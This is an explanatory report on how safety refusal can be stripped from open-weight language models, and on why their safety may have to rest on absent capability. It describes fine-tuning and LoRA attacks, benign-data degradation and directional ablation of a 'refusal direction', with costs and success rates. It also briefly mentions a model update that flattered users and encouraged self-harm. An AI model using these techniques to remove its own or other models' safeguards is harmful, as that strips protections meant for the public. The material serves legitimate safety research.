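# Removing refusal from open-weight language models, and what their safety can rest on

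## Refusal, open weights and the question they raise

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Most open-weight chat models are trained to decline requests for help with things like weapons or fraud, a behaviour researchers call refusal. Because refusal is stored in the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove most of it for a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on the model. The resulting copy, a stripped model, will attempt most of what the original declined. Developers who publish weights therefore have to ask what protects the public once refusal is gone.

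### How a text predictor comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Even a modest research model has several billion weights, and none of them can be read as a rule. The same arithmetic produces the model's facts, grammar, manners and refusals.

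Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains the network solely to predict what comes next in each document of an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

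*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a network can learn skills and knowledge by predicting text. A network continues a worked multiplication best if it can multiply, and the record of a chess game best if it has learned the rules. In the paper's example from fiction, a man's ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a sensible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and knows. Likewise, if the training text includes chemistry papers, malware write-ups and virology textbooks, the network predicts them better by learning their content. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage of training, and that developers have great trouble removing it afterwards.

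Pretraining produces a base model, which has knowledge but no settled character and does not reliably refuse. If someone types in a dangerous question, the model continues the text as similar texts tend to continue, which might mean an answer, another question or a scolding.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. The developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and a character named the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines. A base model can do a rough version of this after seeing a handful of sample conversations. To make the behaviour reliable, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. They first train it on conversations that people have written or selected, then run rounds in which the algorithm rewards replies that human raters prefer. Marks and colleagues say the aim is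 to reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses while "downweighting inaccurate or harmful" ones. When a request is harmful, the rewarded reply is usually a polite refusal.

Researchers call the resulting character the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues describe refusal as one of its traits, like politeness, and hold that the underlying network can still produce many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" them to the persona, which may help explain why refusal is so easy to remove.

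### Who holds the weights

The developer then decides who gets the finished weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the options on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next steps, people can use it through an app, or through an interface (an API) that lets their own programs send requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API while the weights stay on the company's machines. People usually call all of these models closed. From the next step on, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

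Many people call such releases "open source", but that is wrong in most cases, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The training data and pipeline usually stay private, though a few developers publish them. The release behind *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, includes the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The weights alone are enough for someone to alter a model.

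A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so every request passes through them. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, this lets the developer monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can also place separate filters before and after the model to catch dangerous requests and replies that the model's own training let through. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then withdrew the update and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

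When OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, it gave up that option. Casper and colleagues count over three million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete the page, which would deter casual seekers, but the copies on private disks would still work. OpenAI cannot see what their owners do with them or force a correction onto them. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but these do not help much either, since whoever runs the model can leave them switched off.

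*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes three ways a developer can make a model safer, which are to restrict access to it, control its inputs and outputs, or train the model itself to behave. Open release rules out the first two, leaving only what training has put into the weights. Refusal, one of several barriers on a closed model, is often the only one on an open-weight model. It is also vulnerable to tampering, meaning any change that someone other than the developer makes to a model's weights or to its internal activity while it runs.

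Developers still have good reasons to release weights. Tse and colleagues mention researchers who need to inspect a model's internals, organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But open-weight models are becoming more capable. The report estimates, using evidence from before December 2025, that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of them on prominent tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b just 1.2 percentage points behind its leading closed model of the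 time on one test of practical biology knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

The contrast between closed and open models is less clear than it looks. Researchers have undone the safety training of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that restricting downloads leaves this route open. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the attacker's access, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. Thieves could also steal closed weights, which would leave the model as exposed as a published one, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Tse and colleagues note that, even once downloaded, the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the danger from frontier models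 to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Declining to answer and being unable to

Two things can keep a model from doing harm. It may have the knowledge but be trained to decline, a disposition usually called refusal. Or it may lack the knowledge or skill that the harm requires, which is called capability absence.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, similarly distinguish propensities from knowledge. A propensity, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise information. Knowledge in their sense is precise, and a model gets it from a small part of its training text, which a developer can hope to find and leave out. Leaving out a comparable part would not prevent insults, which almost any fluent model can produce.

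Suppose a user asks two chat models which changes would let a certain animal virus spread between people, and neither gives a usable answer. The first, a refusing model, was pretrained on data rich in virology and could answer competently, but post-training taught it to decline such questions, so it gives a short apology. The second is an ignorant model, whose developer removed virology from the data before pretraining and never trained it to decline. It tries to answer and produces fluent but useless general remarks about germs. A tester who checked only whether the replies contained dangerous information would score the two models as equally safe.

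Suppose someone downloads two models, one that could answer a question about viruses but refuses, and one that is willing to answer but doesn't know enough. They briefly fine-tune each on conversations, none about viruses, in which an assistant complies with every request. The first model stops refusing and gives the answer, although the fine-tuning taught it no virology. The second was already compliant, so it still makes only general remarks about germs. To get an answer from it, the downloader would have to find or write accurate texts on virology and train the model on them at length, and someone who could do that well might not need the model.

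O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered material on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and military or criminal uses). They then applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a forbidden subject, to a model trained on the unfiltered text. When they fine-tuned the models on general encyclopedia text unrelated to biology, the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the model it had protected regained that knowledge. The match with the two imaginary models is loose, since circuit breaking is a different safeguard from refusal, and these were small models without chat training, tested on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.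 But the experiment shows the same asymmetry, in that further training on unrelated text can uncover knowledge that a safeguard hides, while it did not supply knowledge that pretraining had left out.

Even if a model lacks information, a user can supply it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Some developers also try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model through further training, called unlearning. An unlearned model may answer test questions as badly as one that was never trained on the subject while still holding most of what it knew, so poor answers alone cannot show whether the knowledge is absent.

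### The argument

Put together, these distinctions yield a short argument about what the safety of open-weight models can rest on:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them.
2. Refusal comes off cheaply.
3. No known training makes refusal durable.
4. Dangerous ability survives the removal of refusal.
5. Ability that a model never learned stays absent.

Conclusion: the safety of an open-weight model against deliberate misuse must rest on absent ability.

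"Deliberate misuse" here means harm by someone who intends it and is willing to tamper with the model to cause it. Most users never modify the weights, and refusal still works for them as the developer intended, so the conclusion does not make refusal useless.

"Durable" is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make this "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is the amount of effort, data and computing needed to undo a safeguard built into the weights. The third premise therefore means that no known method raises that amount enough to stop a determined person.

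"Stays absent" also means only that removing refusal does not give a model an ability it lacks. Someone may still teach the model the subject afterwards, so the premise is weaker if that teaching is easy.

Safety engineers use the term safety case for a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer who accepted the conclusion would have to base the safety case for an open-weight model on inability, with evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous task even after a capable outsider has removed its refusal and trained it further for that task.

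## Removing refusal by fine-tuning

The claim that refusal can be removed cheaply rests first on experiments with fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to teach refusal. Companies also fine-tune models to write in a house style or answer questions about their products, and someone who wants a model without refusals can run the same process on different examples.

### How a few examples change a model

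A language model writes its reply one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given all the text so far, and the software running it picks one of the likelier words. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. Fine-tuning takes a set of requests, each with a target reply, and adjusts the weights so that the target replies become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal in a form that simplifies to

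$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

where $u_i$ is a request, $a_i$ its target reply, $m$ the number of examples, $\theta$ the model's existing weights and $\Delta\theta$ the change that training makes to them. The negative logarithm works as a penalty. It is zero when the model gives the target reply a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. The training algorithm looks for the change in the weights that makes the total penalty as small as possible.

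During fine-tuning, the upward push on a target word's score equals one minus the probability the model currently gives that word, so the least likely words get the strongest push. Suppose a model almost always apologises when someone asks for help with a fraud, and gives only a 1% probability to the word that would open a compliant reply. Training on a compliant reply then pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.99. If the request were harmless and the model already gave the opening word 90%, the push would be only 0.10. Examples of compliance with harmful requests therefore concentrate the training on the choice between refusing and answering. The rest of the reply usually needs less adjustment, because a model that has begun an answer can continue it from what it learned in pretraining.

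The formula covers only requests in the training set, but the effect can spread to others because every request runs through the same weights. Post-training taught the model to give a similar polite refusal to requests about fraud, weapons, harassment and many other subjects. Ten examples from several of these subjects have little in common except that the request is harmful and the reply complies. A small change to whatever produces the shared refusal would reduce the penalty on all ten, while learning ten separate exceptions would probably take more adjustment.

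This account is an inference from how training works, but an experiment can test it. If it is correct, the model should comply after fine-tuning even with harmful requests that were not in the examples.

### The first experiments

In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran that check on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Both models had gone through extensive safety training. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests paired with replies that carried them out.

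The test set had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. None of the requests appeared in the training examples. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The original and fine-tuned models received the same standing instructions, so those instructions cannot account for a difference in the grades. The table gives the share of the 330 requests whose replies were graded 5.

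| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on 330 other requests almost to the maximum, and more data barely changed it. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed somewhat more examples, then levelled off at around 80%. If the models had merely memorised the ten replies, their scores on the other requests would have stayed close to zero.

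Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed only five weight updates for its ten-example run. Qi and colleagues compared this with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training, and concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

### LoRA and the fall in cost

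Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Training has to keep extra numbers in memory for each weight it adjusts, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights this way takes a lot of expensive hardware. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on.

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A matrix $W$ takes in a list of numbers $x$, which represents the text at some point inside the network, and turns it into another list, $Wx$. LoRA adds a second term, so that the output becomes

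$$Wx + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an add-on of rank 8. Here $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so it condenses the incoming list of 4,096 numbers into just 8. $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and expands those 8 numbers back to 4,096. Each of the two holds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, which makes 65,536 together. The original matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216. The add-on is therefore about 0.4% of its size. Training starts with every number in $B$ at zero, which means that the model behaves exactly as before until the first update.

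Low rank also limits what the add-on can do. At rank 8, it can respond to at most eight features of the incoming list and push the output along at most eight directions. That might be too limited to teach a model a large new body of knowledge. If removing refusal fits within such a limit, it probably requires only a simple change, although a model has many matrices, and several small add-ons can together make a more complex change than any one of them.

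In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tried to remove refusal from the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, the most capable open-weight model when it came out. They used one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and spent under $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. They then tested the fine-tuned model on two sets of harmful requests.

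On an existing set of 520 requests, the fine-tuned model refused 5. On a second set of 783 requests in seven categories, written for the study, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned model refused 5. The study also tested a simple wording trick on the original models, to see whether fine-tuning did more than a clever prompt could. With the trick, models in the Llama 2 family still refused 35% to 55% of the 520 requests, while the fine-tuned 70B model refused none.

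Another 103 requests concerned copyright, which Lermen and colleagues had left out of the training examples. Including them raised the overall refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies roughly a dozen refusals among the 103. Compliance therefore extended to a new subject, though a little less completely.

Removing refusal caused no visible loss of general ability. The model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of how well the model writes long answers. Lermen and colleagues withheld the model, the training data and the exact method to prevent misuse, which also makes the result harder for outsiders to reproduce.

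*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported using fine-tuning to remove refusal from Meta's Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50 with the 8-billion-weight version, and in 45 minutes for under $2.50 with the 70-billion-weight version.

A determined group could afford $200 as easily as $2, so these sums matter more for everyone else. Each model also needs to be fine-tuned only once. Lermen and colleagues compare LoRA add-ons to plugins because people can download these small files and attach them to their own copy of a model. Someone with no training skills can use an add-on that somebody else has made.

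### Harmless data weakens refusal too

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusal when nobody intends it to. They fine-tuned the same two models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful. After training on one collection, the share of the 330 harmful requests whose answers received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With another collection, the shares rose to 23.9% and 12.1%. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat to answer questions about images raised its share from 0% to 18.8%.

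These effects are much smaller than those of ten harmful examples, and the models still refused most harmful requests. But the people affected would have no reason to look for them. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high-school pupils and trusts the original developer's safety training to survive. If it didn't survive, the firm's own tests of homework help would not show this.

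There are two possible explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Networks tend to lose older training when they learn something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness and harmlessness are also in tension, so training a model only to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

The effect depends heavily on which harmless data is used. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same kind of harmless data and scored it with the same 330 requests and five-point scale. The original model averaged 1.18. After training on 100 random examples from one collection it averaged 1.13, so they did no measurable damage. Training on the entire collection raised the average to 1.38. But training on 100 statistical outliers, harmless in content but unusual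 for the model, raised it to 3.47, nearly as high as the 3.55 from 100 openly harmful examples.

The same outliers, picked using Llama-2-7B-Chat, also weakened refusal in six other models, including Llama-2-70B-Chat and models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The effect therefore seems unlikely to be specific to one model. The result for random examples is more relevant to an ordinary business, although a large dataset may contain some outliers by chance. Guan and colleagues found that when outliers made up 1% of a larger set of harmless examples, the model became markedly more harmful than one trained on random examples alone.

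Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal in speech models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take spoken input and four collections of harmless recordings. The share of harmful requests the models complied with rose from below 10% to as much as 87.12%, though again only after the researchers had selected which harmless recordings to train on.

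### What this suggests about how refusal is stored

Volkov estimates that pretraining a model with 65 billion weights takes more than 100 years on a single graphics processor. Minutes of further training remove refusal and preserve most of what the model learned. Scores on general tests fall only slightly, which suggests that refusal is a shallow behavior added to abilities that don't depend on it. If refusal were closely tied to the model's knowledge of chemistry, fraud or software, removing it should damage that knowledge.

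Refusal is also easy to preserve during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusal into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. This helps a company that runs the training on its own machines, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave the refusals out. The result suggests that a modest amount of fine-tuning data can either weaken refusal or help preserve it.

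A model may still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can retain information about harmfulness after it starts answering harmful requests, and distinguishes recognising harm from acting on that recognition. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes the related proposal that refusal depends on a routing mechanism near the model's output, which directs harmful requests towards a refusal, and that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this mechanism. That would explain why refusal breaks so easily and why developers can easily restore it.

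Refusal is probably stronger on some subjects than others, however. Qi and colleagues compared categories of harmful request after fine-tuning on harmless data, and found that the models complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests on other subjects. The pattern held across both models and every harmless dataset. The researchers suggest that the developers' safety examples may have covered some subjects better than others, or that the unevenness began in pretraining.

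Researchers have not settled on one explanation for why fine-tuning removes refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the candidates into those based on the model, such as refusal depending on a small number of weights, and those based on the data, such as how closely the new training examples resemble the original safety training.

### Does the finding hold for newer models?

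GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old models, and developers have had time to improve on them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, on 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. These included models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series and five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, covering fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data, with and without LoRA, and direct interference with the model's internal activity.

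They scored the results from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its reply was. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried around 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The figures are therefore worst cases for someone willing to keep trying, and a single careless attempt would usually produce a less harmful model.

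All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special hardening reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data averaged 0.82 and 0.81, so training a tiny fraction of the weights worked about as well on this test as training all of them. Fine-tuning on harmless data again had less effect, averaging 0.35 on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, compared with 0.85 for malicious fine-tuning.

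Some models scored high even before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so fine-tuning had relatively little refusal to remove. The 21 models also include base models, which developers never trained to refuse reliably, so tampering with them tests something slightly different.

The Qwen3 and Llama 3 results give little reason to think that heavier post-training makes refusal harder to remove. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models scored slightly lower on average after tampering than their base versions (0.76 against 0.84 for the 4-billion-parameter pair), but the worst-case scores differed only modestly. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

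Larger models were no more resistant either. Hossain and colleagues ran smaller trials on two of them, using LoRA and 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-weight version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cut refusal below 30% in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and led to a comparable collapse in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

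The 2023 finding holds for open-weight models of up to about 70 billion weights, including ones from 2025. Evidence on the largest models is thinner. OpenAI showed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) how an adversary could disable some of the safety behaviour of gpt-oss-120b. A web explainer, *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, reports that an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which it calls the strongest open-weight model of the time, spent less than $500 on computing to get its fine-tuning result. This second-hand account deserves little weight by itself. There is no obvious reason why the largest models would store refusal more robustly, but the hardware needed to train them costs more.

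### What a compliance score measures

All of these experiments count replies, and the counting methods have known faults. Lermen and colleagues looked for refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases of apology. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes how a model words them. Undercounting makes the removal of refusal look more complete than it is. Lermen and colleagues guarded against this on their own set of requests by having a person read all 886 replies, which is one reason to trust that result more than the one from the older set, where they relied on the phrases.

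Most later experiments use another language model as the judge, as Qi and colleagues did. Unlike a list of phrases, a language model can take a reply's meaning into account, but it can also be wrong, and it may favour replies from models like itself. The 2026 experiment therefore used a judge from outside the tested model's family. It also included 350 harmless requests, to detect any model that looks safe only because it refuses everything.

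A more basic problem is that even a perfect judge of compliance does not measure the quality of the answers. Volkov points out that the usual success rate measures an attempt to reply, so a model could score highly while producing gibberish. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and maximised the harmfulness score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with almost anything but had lost much of the knowledge that might make its compliance dangerous. Guan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 on a test of conversational ability before fine-tuning and between 2.9 and 4.1 after training on any set of 100 examples, harmful or not. Some of their models answered harmful requests in a single word.

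More careful fine-tuning does less damage to a model's abilities, but it may still do some. Volkov's version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 matched the original on most tests, but dropped from about 76% to 68% on school mathematics problems, which require several steps of reasoning. Part of that gap may be noise, because he used a shortened test.

Volkov's results also illustrate the difference between willingness and ability. His harmful requests included some for copyrighted text, which counted as successes only if the model reproduced the actual text. On other subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, a reply counted if the model tried to help, whether or not the information was right. After fine-tuning, the same 8-billion-weight model's success rate rose from 4% to 96% on chemical and biological requests but fell from 27% to 17% on copyrighted text. The most likely reason for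 the fall is that fine-tuning made the model willing to recite texts it could not recall. Nobody checked whether the chemical and biological answers were correct, so the 96% doesn't show how many would have worked.

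## The refusal direction

Because a small LoRA add-on is enough to remove refusal, something fairly simple inside the model may control it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) identified a candidate in the numbers a chat model computes as it processes a request. The candidate is a direction, given by the difference between the average numbers for harmful requests and those for harmless ones. When the researchers cancelled that direction, the models largely stopped refusing, without any fine-tuning.

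### A model's activity as a list of numbers

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activity, the numbers it computes from the text, changes with each request. The model splits the text into words and pieces of words and gives each one a starting list of numbers. Every list in a model has the same length, which is 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight version.

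Each list then passes through the model's layers (Llama-2-70B has 80). Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier words, and the second works on each word's list separately. Each part produces a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last word's list into probabilities for the next word.

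A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 5,120 numbers is also an arrow, in a space with 5,120 dimensions where the same arithmetic works. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In early language models, the difference between the lists for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction represented gender. More recently, researchers strengthened one direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and its replies began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge.

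The hypothesis has known exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that some models place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. How researchers define the concept also matters. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a simple linear test could tell black stones from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the test instead had to identify which stones belonged to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is clear only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the concept and the test data.

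### The two formulas

To look for a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the activity at the same layer and the same position in the text each time, then averaged it over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Dividing $r$ by its own length gives an arrow of length 1 that points the same way, written $\hat r$. The second formula removes whatever part of an activity $x$ lies along that arrow:

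$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The result, called the component, measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. The formula subtracts this component and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. This operation is directional ablation, often called "abliteration" when applied to refusal. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every word so that no part of the network could reintroduce the direction.

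Suppose a model's lists have only two numbers, and harmful requests average (4, 5) while harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the activity (5, 5), its component along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

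| Activity | Component before | After ablation | Component after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Harmful average (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 |
| Harmless average (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 |

The two averages end up at the same point. This always happens where $r$ was measured, because the whole difference between them lies along $r$. Individual requests still differ in other ways, as the first row shows.

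When an activation has only two numbers, ablation removes most of the activity. In a real model it removes one dimension out of thousands, so it can leave most of the model's other behaviour unchanged.

The direction can also be added. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (1, 1) gives (4, 5), the harmful average. If the direction controls refusal, adding it should make the model start refusing harmless requests.

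### Thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They computed a separate direction for each model. The test used 100 harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud, malware and harassment, and 100 harmless ones, none of which had been used to compute the directions.

Originally, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Cancelling the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of replies to harmful requests containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate harm-detection model classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

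Some of that 15% may be replies that are neither refusals nor harmful. When the researchers asked a modified Llama 3 for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, it offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded from the two results that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They also made the cancellation permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

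Adding or cancelling a direction artificially doesn't show whether it does the same job when nobody interferes. Arditi and colleagues tested this in Qwen 1.8B, a small model, using a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request. Harmful requests normally gave the model's activity a strong component along the refusal direction. Adding the string reduced that component to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it strong. The attention heads that usually draw on the harmful request also shifted to the string. This suggests that the direction matters in ordinary use too, although the evidence comes from one model and one string.

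### Refusal that survives the cut

Arditi and colleagues found that whether cancelling the direction works can depend on what else is in the text. This means that refusal does not depend entirely on the direction. They gave the permanently modified models 159 harmful requests from another test set, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

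| Modified model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 system prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas the Qwen prompt only tells it to be a helpful assistant. To test whether this stricter wording explained the difference in results, Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 prompt to the two smaller Qwen models. Their rates of harmful answers barely fell, to 75.5% and 78.0%. The researchers then tried 12 system prompts on both 7-billion-weight models. The Llama 2 model's rate averaged 30.0% and varied widely from prompt to prompt, while the Qwen model's stayed close to 77%. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 models respond more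 strongly to system prompts in general.

So the Llama 2 models have another way to avoid harmful answers. Removing the refusal direction seems to stop them from refusing by default, but they can still follow a system prompt that tells them to avoid harm. The scores count harmful answers, not refusals, so some of the difference could come from vague or harmless replies. The system prompt doesn't protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can delete the prompt.

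### Many directions that control refusal

One direction is enough to switch refusal off in these models, but others might work too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They counted a direction as controlling refusal if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and cancelling it made the model answer harmful requests without much change to its replies to harmless ones.

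Wollschläger and colleagues found cone-shaped regions of directions that control refusal. A cone here contains every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative weights. In two dimensions, the mixtures of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fill the quarter of the plane between them, including (0.6, 0.8). Every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal. The researchers built cones with different numbers of basic directions and tested 256 sampled directions from each. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Results for the weakest directions got worse as dimensions were added, and larger Qwen models could support more dimensions than smaller ones.

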